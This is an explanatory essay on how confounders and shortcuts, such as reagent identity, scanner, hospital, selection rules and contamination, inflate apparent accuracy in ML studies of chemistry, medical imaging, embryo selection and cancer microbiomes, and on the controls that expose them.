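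Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning*, studied how isoxazoles, small rings found in some drug-like molecules, interfere with a palladium-catalysed reaction that drug makers use to attach nitrogen to a ring of carbon atoms. A robot ran 4,608 reactions, including controls, that combined 15 starting materials, 4 ligands (molecules that bind to the palladium), 3 bases and 23 isoxazole additives. The researchers then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the yield from 120 chemical descriptors that software calculated for each reaction.

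The model trained on a random 70% of the reactions and predicted the yields of the rest with an R² of 0.92. Ahneman and colleagues then shuffled each descriptor in turn, retrained the model and recorded how much the error grew. Four of the five most important descriptors described the additive, including the C3 shift, a calculated magnetic property of one of its carbon atoms. These descriptors suggested that additives that readily accept electrons harm the reaction most. Ahneman and colleagues hypothesised that the palladium inserts itself into the bond between nitrogen and oxygen in these additives instead of reacting with the starting material.

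In their *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”* (2018), Chuang and Keiser replaced each reagent's chemical descriptors with a set of random numbers and trained the same kind of model. Its accuracy on the random split was nearly identical to that of the model trained on the descriptors. They concluded that the experiment could not distinguish a model trained on chemistry from one trained on random values.

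The random numbers work because the reactions reuse the same 45 reagents. Each additive occurs in 180 combinations of the other ingredients, and about 126 of them are in the training data. If an additive ruins most of those reactions, the model learns to predict a low yield whenever that additive's numbers appear again. The numbers serve only to identify the additive. Chuang and Keiser also tried one-hot features, which give each reagent its own column containing a 1 if the reagent is present and a 0 if it is not. These also did about as well.

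This weakens the claim about important descriptors. A model can use any property that differs between additives to identify them, so shuffling that property may make the predictions worse even if it has nothing to do with the chemistry. Chuang and Keiser also showed that random forests can favour some descriptors over others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. As Keiser explains in UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* (2019), the chemical features may still matter to the reactions, but the study had failed to prove it.

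### The reply, and tests on unseen additives

Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues (2018), in *Response to Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling”*, accept that a random split cannot show the value of chemical descriptors. They argue that the right test uses additives absent from the training data. The name of a new additive is useless for prediction, but a chemical descriptor may still show that the additive resembles a harmful one.

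The original study had included such a test. The model was trained on the additives from two plates of reactions and reached an R² of about 0.8 on the eight from a third. But Chuang and Keiser's random features did about as well on this test too. Estrada and colleagues found that six of those eight additives have average yields, so a model that predicts the average for every new additive does well. For one of the two exceptions, a mildly harmful additive, the chemical model reached an R² of 0.90 and the one-hot model 0.31.

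Chuang and Keiser had also held out the second plate, and the chemical model's R² fell to 0.19. Estrada and colleagues object that all four of the strongly harmful additives were on that plate, so the training data contained none. When they moved one of the four into the training data and put an average additive in its place, the chemical model's R² rose to 0.64, compared with 0.19 for the one-hot model on the same altered test set.

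They then built 14 test sets by swapping out every possible combination of one, two or three of the harmful additives. They kept the chemical descriptors for the other reagents and varied only the information about the additive.

| Information about the additive | Average R² over 14 test sets |
|---|---|
| Chemical descriptors | 0.63 |
| None | 0.54 |
| Random numbers | 0.47 |
| One-hot features | 0.36 |

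Estrada and colleagues emphasise the difference between 0.63 and 0.36, which they report as statistically significant. The row with no information about the additives is a better comparison, because name tags for additives that never recur misled the model and it did better without them. Compared with that row, the additives' chemistry raised R² by 0.09, a much smaller improvement.

The 14 test sets are also far from independent, because they all come from the same plate and differ only in which harmful additives remain. Estrada and colleagues designed them after learning which additives were harmful. When they instead ranked the additives by yield and held out every fourth one, the averages were closer, at 0.69 for the chemical model and 0.61 for the one-hot model.

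Another of their checks does not address the criticism. They shuffled the yields among the reactions and retrained the chemical model, which then had an R² of −0.01. This shows that the original model had found a real pattern in the data. But a model based on name tags would fail the same test just as badly, because an additive's tag would no longer be linked to low yields.

Estrada and colleagues repeated the analysis with a random forest designed to avoid biased importance scores, and the C3 shift was again among the five most important descriptors. This makes it less likely that the algorithm's bias produced the ranking, but the model could still be using the C3 shift partly as an identifier. Estrada and colleagues similarly concede that, with so few bases and catalysts, it is hard to tell whether the model uses their chemistry or merely identifies them.

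The best evidence for the hypothesis about palladium came from laboratory experiments. Ahneman and colleagues mixed the isoxazoles with the lowest and highest C3 shifts in their test set separately with a palladium compound. The one with the lowest shift did not react. The one with the highest shift formed a new compound within an hour, and further measurements strongly suggested that palladium had entered the bond between nitrogen and oxygen. When this isoxazole competed with a normal starting material, the palladium reacted with both in roughly equal amounts.

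The random-number control does not weaken this experiment's result, because the experiment does not depend on how the model made its predictions. The experiment shows that the proposed side reaction can happen, but not how much of the lost yield it explains, because it involved only two isoxazoles and a different palladium compound from the ones in the yield experiments. Ahneman and colleagues say that chemists could have reached the hypothesis by other means.

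### How the choice of test changes the verdict

Chuang and Keiser's control and the reply to it both depend on how researchers split the data. Zahrt, Henle and Denmark (2020), in *Cautionary Guidelines for Machine Learning Studies with Combinatorial Datasets*, showed this with 1,075 reactions they had run earlier for another purpose. The reactions combined 43 catalysts with 25 pairs of starting materials, and the models predicted how strongly each catalyst favours one of two mirror-image products.

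They trained models on 384 reactions and tested them on the other 691. When they chose the training reactions at random, none of their three sets of chemical descriptors did significantly better than random numbers. When they kept certain catalysts and starting materials out of the training set, all three did significantly better than both random numbers and one-hot features. For reactions in which every ingredient was new, random numbers and one-hot features failed completely, while the chemical descriptors still gave some useful predictions.

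Both comparisons used the same chemical descriptors and reactions. A researcher who ran the controls on only the random split would have concluded that the descriptors might contain no useful chemistry. Without the controls, the researcher would have seen accurate predictions and might have interpreted the descriptors as causes. Zahrt and colleagues therefore recommend combining the controls with tests on new ingredients, and repeating the test with several splits in case one gives a good result by chance.

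Testing a model on new ingredients does not remove collection artifacts that are shared across ingredients. *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction* (Voinarovska, Kabeshov and colleagues, 2023) describes one such artifact in reactions extracted from American patents. Small-scale entries are often preliminary trials, whereas large-scale ones usually follow a long search for the best conditions. A model that could infer the scale might therefore predict a high yield without capturing why the reaction works, even for ingredients it had never seen. The appropriate control would be a model that receives only the scale.

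### Beer and refried beans in knee X-rays

Researchers can also keep the real input and predict an outcome that it should not reveal. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling did this with knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of joint disease. They trained a standard image network to predict which patients avoid beer and which avoid refried beans. According to Medical Independent (2025), the AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

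Neither habit is known to leave a mark on the knee. But if someone had reported an AUC of 0.73 for an unfamiliar disease, readers might have believed that the network had found an early sign of it. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls the network's heatmaps spurious. A heatmap method marks the most influential parts of any image, even when the outcome has nothing to do with the knee.

The team examined how the study had gathered its images to find the source of the predictions. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from Dartmouth Health, the team's own institution, names differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. The team also found that a network could learn to predict the year of an X-ray. A related paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), treats the clinical centre as a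 potential shortcut. People in different parts of the country eat and drink differently, so recognising the centre could help a network predict their habits.

Attempts to remove the shortcuts had little success. Hill reports that when the team prevented a network from learning one shortcut, the network learned another that it had previously ignored. This makes it hard to clean a dataset one artifact at a time, and hard to establish exactly what the beer predictions were based on. A network can learn the site or the year from an X-ray, but that does not show that the beer model used either. Similarly, Goodfire's probes could not show which property of the DNA its Alzheimer's model used.

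Some of the signal may come from the knee itself. Men and women differ on average in bone size and in how much beer they drink, so a network could use real anatomy to predict drinking. Hill says the problem goes beyond clues to race or gender, but we can't tell from an AUC of 0.73 how much each source contributes. The outcome is impossible only in the sense that beer has no known direct effect that would show in these images.

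The amount that shortcuts add can differ from 0.73 for other predictions from this dataset. Suppose 80% of the people who avoid beer went to one of two clinics, compared with 20% of those who drink it. The clinic alone would then predict the habit with an AUC of 0.80, but it would predict a disease equally common at both clinics with an AUC of only 0.5. An impossible outcome is a fair control for a disease only if it varies across clinics, machines and years about as much as the disease does.

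The result shows that a moderately high AUC from such images is weak evidence of a medical discovery. Murphy's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* quotes the team as saying that deep learning "was designed for prediction, not hypothesis testing", and that discoveries made with it need much more proof than a correlation.

### Sexual orientation and photographs from dating websites

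A similar control was part of the dispute over Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski's 2018 study, in which a network predicted sexual orientation from dating photographs. Sullivan objected that grooming could explain the network's success just as well as the developers' theory about prenatal hormones could.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell tested how well such habits predict sexual orientation by surveying 8,000 Americans about their orientation and appearance, including makeup, glasses and facial hair. In hypothetical pairs of one lesbian and one straight woman, guessing that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight, and tossing a coin if both or neither do, was right 63% of the time. Adding six more yes-or-no questions, mostly about appearance, raised this to 70%. Wang and Kosinski's network had scored 71% for women when it had one photograph of each.

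The survey used no photographs and measured no faces, so it shows that a score of about 70% is possible without any difference in anatomy, though it does not show what the network used. The paper reporting it also suggests that straight and gay people tend to hold the camera at different angles, which changes the apparent shape of the nose and jaw.

A 2019 replication by John Leuner supported one part of this criticism and went against another. Using 20,910 new photographs from dating websites, he confirmed that a network could predict sexual orientation, with 68% accuracy for men and 77% for women. A model given only heavily blurred faces still reached 63% and 72%, which means that much of the information remained without fine facial detail. But he found no correlation between head angle and sexual orientation, and his models' predictions held up when people deliberately changed their makeup,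 glasses or facial hair. He left open how much of the signal came from the shape of the face and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle.

Wang and Kosinski had themselves reported that their network used both lasting features, such as nose shape, and changeable ones, such as grooming. They regarded both as consistent with the hormone theory, because gay men and women tended to look less typical of their sex in both respects. On that view, evidence that the network relied on eyeshadow would not count against the theory, but the network's accuracy would also be a weak test of it. Lockhart and Jacobs (2021) warn more generally in *Scientific Argument with Supervised Learning* that a scientific argument built on a classifier can reinforce an assumption while appearing to test it.

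## Comparing results within and across sites, devices and selection rules

The beer predictions did not show how much each shortcut contributed to the AUC. Researchers who know which device took each image can learn more by calculating the AUC separately for each device.

Suppose scanner A images 800 sick and 200 healthy people, and scanner B images 200 sick and 800 healthy people. These are the same proportions as in the scanner world, so a model that uses only the scanner's mark and scores images from A higher will again have a pooled AUC of 0.80. Sorting the million pairs of one sick and one healthy person by scanner shows where the 0.80 comes from.

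| Sick patient's scanner | Healthy person's scanner | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 640,000 | Correct |
| A | A | 160,000 | Tie |
| B | B | 160,000 | Tie |
| B | A | 40,000 | Wrong |

Within each scanner every pair is a tie, so the AUC is only 0.50.

The mark helps only when the two people in a pair were scanned on different scanners, which is true of 68% of these pairs. A model that detected a real change in the tissue would normally score above 0.50 within each scanner too, except at a hospital like the one where the nurse assigned patients by how their tissue looked.

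### Microscopes and pipettes in images of embryos

*Identifying potential sources of bias in deep learning models for embryo assessment* (2021), an abstract in *Fertility and Sterility*, reports the same pattern in real images. Researchers collected about 8,000 pictures of embryos from 11 American fertility clinics, which used three types of microscope. Each embryo had led to a pregnancy, had failed to, or had an abnormal number of chromosomes (aneuploidy). They trained networks on 70% of the pictures to rank embryos by their chance of success, and tested the networks on the rest.

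When the researchers simply pooled the pictures, the AUC was 0.75 overall but only 0.51 at the worst clinic. They traced the discrepancy to two artifacts. Each type of microscope had its own optical signature, and some pictures showed foreign objects such as a holding pipette, a fine glass tube that keeps an embryo still. If a signature or object was more common among the successful embryos in the training data, the network gave higher scores to pictures that contained it, whatever the embryo looked like. Embryologists use holding pipettes when they take cells for a chromosome test, which may be why the pipettes correlated with the outcome.

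The researchers then balanced the data by adjusting the ratio of successes to failures for each type of microscope and for the pictures with foreign objects. The overall AUC fell to 0.72, and the lowest AUC at any clinic rose to 0.61.

The overall figure changed so little that hardly anyone would have noticed a problem. The change at the worst clinic is larger but less certain. Clinics averaged about 220 test pictures each, which gives an AUC a standard error of roughly 0.04, and the lowest of 11 clinic AUCs will tend to be low partly by chance.

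Loewke, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization of an artificial intelligence model for ranking static images*, followed up with data on 5,923 transferred and 2,614 aneuploid embryos from a consortium of 11 American clinics. They identified and reduced the same two biases. Their model's AUC ranged from 0.6 to 0.7, and it outperformed manual grading both overall and within clinics. Attribution methods showed that its features largely overlapped with those embryologists use. The comparison within clinics is better evidence than the overall one, because the microscope can affect how the embryo looks as well as the background.

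Balancing works only for the variables that researchers balance. Microscopes of the same type may still differ, as Bender and colleagues' scanners did. Balancing variables one at a time can also miss their combinations. Suppose every successful embryo was photographed either on microscope A with a pipette or on microscope B without one, and every failed embryo either on A without a pipette or on B with one, with equal numbers in all four groups. Successes and failures are then equally common on each microscope, and with or without a pipette, but a model that uses both clues can predict every outcome.

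### Embryos that embryologists discarded

Selection rules can raise an AUC much as devices can. *Robust and generalizable embryo selection based on artificial intelligence* (Berntsen, Rimestad and colleagues, 2022) describes iDAScore, software that ranks embryos from time-lapse videos. The data covered 115,832 embryos from 18 clinics. Embryologists had transferred 14,644 of these to patients, and 4,337 of the transfers led to a fetal heartbeat. The other 101,188 embryos had been discarded on an embryologist's judgement or because of aneuploidy. Berntsen and colleagues labelled all the discarded embryos as failures.

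On test data, the AUC was 0.95 over all embryos and 0.67 among the transferred ones. Discarded embryos make up 91% of the failures, so about nine in ten of the pairs used to compute the overall AUC compare a successful embryo with one a clinic had rejected. The model must have ranked about 98% of those pairs correctly for the overall AUC to reach 0.95.

A discarded embryo never had a chance to implant, so its label records the decision to discard it, not an outcome. The model might therefore have learned only to imitate embryologists. Berntsen and colleagues trained models on three different mixtures of embryos, and the results help assess this possibility.

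| Successful transfers | Failed transfers | Discarded embryos | AUC, transferred | AUC, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 0% | 0.680 | 0.903 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.686 | 0.907 |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.687 | 0.954 |

Two of the models were trained without discarded embryos but still reached an AUC of about 0.90 over all embryos. The patterns they learned from successful and failed transfers also separated the successful embryos from the discarded ones. Clinics' decisions to discard embryos therefore partly track visible quality that matters for implantation. Adding discarded embryos to the training data raised the overall AUC to 0.954 but did not significantly improve performance among transferred embryos. This gain reflects better recognition of embryos that clinics reject more than better prediction of which of the others will implant.

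Kragh and Karstoft (2021), in *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence*, argue that the right test population depends on how a clinic will use the model. Software that sorts every embryo should be tested on every embryo, while software that helps choose among embryos an embryologist has already approved should be tested on those. The figure of 0.95 includes the embryologists' decisions, and the 0.67 comes from a group they had already made more alike by removing the worst-looking embryos, so neither directly measures how strongly a visible feature affects implantation.

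A later version of the software shows how selection can hide a real signal. *Development and validation of deep learning based embryo selection* (Lassen, Kragh and colleagues, 2023) used 181,428 embryos from 22 clinics. For embryos grown for at least five days, the AUC was 0.954 overall but 0.707 among those transferred. At one clinic, the AUC among transferred embryos was only 0.516, almost the same as the lowest figure in the study of 11 clinics, where the researchers found artifacts.

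Here the likely explanation was instead how the clinic selected embryos. It was the only clinic that routinely tested chromosomes, and it transferred only embryos with the normal number. Lassen and colleagues expected this to lower the AUC of any model whose scores are related to chromosomal normality. At that clinic, the model separated normal from abnormal embryos with an AUC of 0.68. An AUC near 0.50 at one site can therefore mean that the site's selection rule has removed the difference the model detects.

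Even a comparison within one clinic mixes embryos from different patients. Kragh and Karstoft point out that success rates fall with age, so giving a model the patient's age can raise its AUC. But age doesn't help an embryologist choose between two embryos from the same patient. Kragh and Karstoft also recommend keeping all of a couple's embryos together in either the training data or the test data. Lassen and colleagues kept embryos from the same treatment together, while Berntsen and colleagues had split the embryos individually.

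### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examined 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network in Indiana. Ranking patients only by whether they came from Mount Sinai or the NIH predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861.

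A network trained on X-rays from both of those hospitals reached the following AUCs.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana, not used in training | 0.815 |

The pooled figure is higher than either hospital's own because most pairs contain one patient from each hospital. With these rates of pneumonia, about 73% of the pairs compare a patient with pneumonia at Mount Sinai with a patient without it at the NIH. Knowing the hospital is enough to rank those pairs correctly, and another network could identify the hospital from the X-ray in more than 99.9% of cases at both hospitals.

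The network had still learned something that helped within hospitals. Its AUC at Mount Sinai matched the 0.802 of a network trained only on Mount Sinai's X-rays. It also did somewhat better in Indiana than the networks trained on a single hospital, although the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the uncertainty is large. Much of the 0.931 came from the difference between the hospitals, but the fall to 0.815 does not mean that the network made no use of the lungs.

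Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only the pneumonia rates in each hospital's samples. They drew samples of 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall rate at 5%.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks trained on unequal rates did better on the pooled test but worse in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison, because real hospitals differ in many ways at once. Mount Sinai's labels, for example, marked pneumonia as present if a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, while the other two sources used stricter rules.

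A comparison within one hospital may still mix images from different devices. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Zech and colleagues discovered only later, by looking through the images, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours.

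### COVID-19 images from sources with only one diagnosis

Researchers can't compare patients within a source if everyone in it has the same diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found this problem in the data behind several early COVID-19 detectors. The X-rays of infected patients came from an online collection of images, many of them cropped from scientific publications, while the X-rays of people without COVID-19 came from the NIH. A detector could therefore use any difference between the two collections as a sign of the disease.

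DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on such data and tested them on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. The networks lost half of their predictive performance. Performance also dropped sharply when networks were trained on the Spanish data and tested on the original data, even though the Spanish images of infected and uninfected patients came from one region. Those images still came from separate collections made at different times, and only one collection drew on several hospitals.

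A model can perform worse on new data even if it has learned real signs of disease. For example, images chosen for publication may show more obvious disease than those of patients who only had a positive test. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish X-rays, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The drop in performance remained, and simpler models did no better.

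Radiographers place letters or metal tokens in an X-ray to mark the left or right side of the body, and these markers differed between the collections. When the researchers swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the predictions moved towards the diagnosis associated with each marker. They moved much more than they did for most swaps of random patches of the same size. This shows that the networks used the markers, which the drop in performance could not show by itself.

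*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looked for less visible differences by testing whether networks that respond to image sharpness or contrast could separate positive from negative images. They could in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Better curation can therefore remove some known shortcuts, but it does not guarantee stable performance. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of X-rays from the same institution, collected over a period that ended almost a year later.

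### Matching patients with and without a hip fracture

If each site has patients with and without the disease, researchers can match them on variables such as age and imaging device. For every image from a patient with the disease, they choose one from a similar patient without it. The matched variables then no longer predict the diagnosis in the test set, so a model that depends on them loses the advantage they gave it.

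*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture according to the radiologists' notes. A model based on the images had an AUC of 0.78. A model based only on facts about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as urgent, had an AUC of 0.89. Adding the image to those facts did not improve the prediction.

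Badgeley and colleagues then tested the image model on increasingly well-matched sets of about 410 X-rays, half of them with fractures.

| Variables matched | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of those and the hospital's procedures | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from guessing. A researcher who had matched only on age and sex, as is more common, would have concluded that the model was sound.

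Matching does not always have this effect. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another team's fracture detector, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That detector first located the hip joint and then examined it at high resolution, which probably made edge markers less useful and fractures easier to see. Its training data also contained a higher proportion of fractures. But the test was less strict because fewer variables were available for matching.

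Matching can also remove a real signal. Suppose a model predicts fractures by detecting thin bone, which breaks more easily and is more common in older people. Among people matched for age, sex and body mass index, bone density will vary less, so the model's AUC will fall even though the feature is biological. Researchers call this over-adjustment. The clinic that transferred only embryos with normal chromosomes had in effect matched its embryos on a cause of failure.

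Over-adjustment probably doesn't explain the 0.52. The unmatched model was supposed to detect an existing fracture, and a visible break should still distinguish patients who are otherwise alike. But the same result would be much harder to interpret if the hypothesis were that thin bone leads to fractures. Before matching on a variable, researchers have to decide whether it belongs to the collection process or lies on the path from the feature to the disease.

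### Keeping hospitals apart in studies of tumours

Researchers can also hold out a site by training a model on data from some hospitals and testing it on data from others. A pattern that identifies one hospital then helps the model little in testing, because no hospital appears in both sets. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) applied this method to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour slides and genetic data from many hospitals, in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*.

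Howard and colleagues' networks identified which hospital had supplied a slide, with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998 depending on the type of cancer. Standardising the stain colours lowered these figures, but not below 0.85. Part of a hospital's signature could be biological, since hospitals treat different populations. But when Howard and colleagues predicted the hospital from patients' clinical characteristics, the average AUC was only 0.623. This suggests that most of the signature comes from how the slides are prepared and scanned.

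They then predicted 58 features of the patients and tumours in two ways. In the standard test, they divided the patients into three groups regardless of hospital, trained on two and tested on the third, and rotated the groups. In the stricter test, they kept all of a hospital's patients in the same group. An optimisation program chose which hospitals to put together so that each feature was about equally common in all three groups.

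Of the 56 features that the networks could predict in the standard test, 51 had a lower AUC in the stricter one, and 20 were no longer detectable.

| Feature | AUC, standard test | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion, squamous lung cancer | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Mucinous tissue type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

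The features that held up best were mostly known to affect the tissue, such as tumour grade and which of two main types a breast cancer was. Some genetic predictions also held up, including BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer, which other studies had confirmed in separate data. This agreement is some evidence that the stricter test removes more artifacts than biological signal.

A failed prediction was not necessarily an artifact. Some of the mutations are rare, and Howard and colleagues acknowledge that chance could change their AUCs. Keeping hospitals apart also limits how the researchers can arrange the groups. In the colorectal data, one group contained more than three quarters of the patients whose status was known for a DNA repair defect, because one organisation had supplied most of them. A network can fail in such a test because it had too few suitable examples to learn from.

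A real feature may also look different in another population or be common in only some hospitals. Failure at a new site therefore weakens a hypothesis but does not show why the result failed to hold.

### Hospital signatures in foundation models

Many researchers now start from a foundation model, a large network that others have trained on a broad collection of images. They train only a small classifier of their own on its embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes for each image. The embeddings can therefore bring a hospital's signature into a discovery study before the researchers have labelled any images.

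de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten such models for tumour slides. They took 2,000 small patches from slides of five cancers and five medical centres, and found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings to each one. Their robustness index is

R = (neighbours with the same cancer) / (neighbours from the same centre),

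with both counts summed over all patches. If an average patch has 30 neighbours with the same cancer and 40 from the same centre, R is 0.75. A value above 1 means that the cancer influences the arrangement more than the centre does. Only one model, Virchow2, passed that mark, with 1.2.

For another model, Phikon-v2, the index was 0.74. A simple classifier using its embeddings identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer with 83%. De Jong and colleagues also looked at its mistakes between breast and colon cancer, both of which came from all five centres. If centres did not matter, then when a patch's neighbours led to the wrong diagnosis, about one in five of the misleading neighbours should have come from the patch's own centre. Among the closest ones, over 95% did. This is better evidence than the 99.3% because it connects the centre signature with actual errors.

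No model has been free of the problem in larger tests. In an evaluation of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and models trained on more data tended to score higher. Standardising the stains and also correcting the embeddings for centre differences did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), researchers instead trained ten models further to reduce the signatures, and measured robustness on PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 centres.

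A network can detect these signatures without being trained on medical images. *Biased data, biased AI* compared two networks of the same design on 8,579 slides from the cancer atlas. Features from the network trained on non-medical pictures identified the hospital with 70% accuracy, compared with over 86% for features from the network trained to classify cancers in the atlas. Similarly, when Badgeley and colleagues put their hip X-rays through a network trained on everyday photographs, the largest differences between the images corresponded to the scanner used.

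*Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2025) reports that shortcuts are widespread in models trained without labels, including some used on medical images. Classifiers built on these models performed worse when the mix of data changed. Tools for examining embeddings are becoming easier to use, and *ShortKit-ML*, released in 2026, combines several methods for detecting shortcuts in medical images. But as with Goodfire's probes, finding a signature in the embeddings does not show that a classifier uses it.

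### Testing whether a model uses what it encodes

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the information a model encodes from the information it uses by varying how much the model encodes. Its main example is a network that detects fluid around the lungs and might use signs of the patient's age.

They also trained the network to predict age. Strengthening this second task during training made the network encode more about age, and reversing its training signal made it encode less. They trained 125 versions across 25 settings and used a linear probe to measure how well each one encoded age.

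For each version, they also measured how much the rates of correct and false alarms changed with age. If the network uses age as a shortcut, these rates should change more in versions that encode more about age. The probe predicts age with less error in those versions, so a shortcut appears as a negative correlation between the probe's error and the size of the change.

| Task and data | Correlation | p-value |
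|---|---|---|
| Fluid, original data | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Fluid, age difference between sick and healthy increased | −0.668 | Below 0.001 |
| Fluid, ages balanced | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne in skin images | −0.177 | 0.075 |

When Brown and colleagues strengthened or removed the link between fluid and age, the results for fluid moved as expected, which serves as a positive control. The comparison also showed that encoding is a poor guide, because among networks that encoded age equally well, those trained on balanced data were almost equally accurate at every age, while those trained on the altered data were not.

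Brown and colleagues offered acne as the counterexample. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and it missed more acne in older patients. Yet they found no significant correlation and concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. The evidence for this is weak, because the correlation for acne (−0.177) is close to the one they counted as a shortcut for fluid (−0.224). Only the fluid correlation passed the usual significance threshold, but the difference between the two may not be significant.

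Brown and colleagues tested age and race, but a researcher worried about scanners could make identifying the scanner the network's second task and see whether errors changed as the network encoded more or less about it. This would require a scanner label for every image and versions of the network that varied widely in how much they encoded about the scanner. The method detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure how much of the accuracy the shortcut explains. Suppressing the scanner's signature could also suppress a real feature that looks similar, so a lower AUC afterwards would be ambiguous.

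### Artifacts that every site shares

None of these comparisons can expose an artifact that accompanies the disease at every site, as in Oh and Jin's example of patients' posture. Chest tubes may be a real case, because doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung and they often appear in X-rays labelled with that condition. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, the network might do well at a new site and still miss patients who had not yet been treated.

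DeGrave and colleagues found possible examples in their COVID-19 data. Networks could predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If either is related to infection in both places, it can support predictions in both. They conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, since half of it disappeared on new data and some of the rest could come from such clues. They did not measure how much these clues contributed to the detectors' performance, so the size of that last part is uncertain.

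Researchers could test whether a model relies on chest tubes by using X-rays taken before doctors inserted the tubes. They can check for a device artifact by rescanning the same specimen on another machine.

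## Reanalysis from raw data: the cancer microbiome

Comparing sites and devices can expose artifacts that arise when researchers collect samples or images. Artifacts can also arise later, when software turns a machine's raw output into the table a model learns from. To find these, researchers have to reprocess the raw output.

This happened to a prominent study of microbes in cancer. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), Poore, Kopylova and colleagues searched for microbial DNA and RNA in 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the same collection whose tumour slides carry hospital signatures. Laboratories had sequenced the samples to study human genes, but sequencing records whatever genetic material is present. Some of the millions of short stretches it records, called reads, could therefore come from bacteria or viruses in the tumour.

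The researchers counted the reads from each of 1,993 microbial genera and trained models to tell each cancer type from all the others. *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) summarises the study as finding a distinctive microbial signature in 32 of 33 cancer types, with most of the models 95% to 100% accurate. For 20 cancer types, microbial DNA in the patients' blood was enough to distinguish them, which raised the prospect of a blood test for many cancers. According to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), the study was key to the founding of the company Micronoma and had been cited 610 times.

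### Organisms that do not live in people

The first sign of trouble was in the feature rankings the researchers had published for their models. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023), in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, looked up the top-ranked organisms in the models trained on the most strictly decontaminated data.

| Cancer | Top-ranked genus | Where it is normally found |
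|---|---|---|
| Adrenal cortex | *Hepandensovirus* | Crustaceans |
| Bladder | *Leucothrix* | Seaweed |
| Cervix | *Velarivirus* | Grapevines |
| Colon | *Tritimovirus* | Cereals |
| Prostate | *Ignicoccus* | Hydrothermal vents on the sea floor |

The adrenal model appeared to work well. Adrenal tumours made up only 0.44% of the data, but the model found 96% of them, and 71% of the samples it identified as adrenal tumours were in fact adrenal tumours. *Hepandensovirus* had an importance score of 9,431, while the next highest genus had 973.

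Some rankings made sense. The top genus for liver cancer was *Orthohepadnavirus*, which includes the hepatitis B virus, a known cause of the disease. Gihawi and his co-authors took the strange organisms as a reason to examine the data, not as proof of an error. The data for plausible organisms had problems too. The counts for *Streptococcus*, which is common in people, were far too high.

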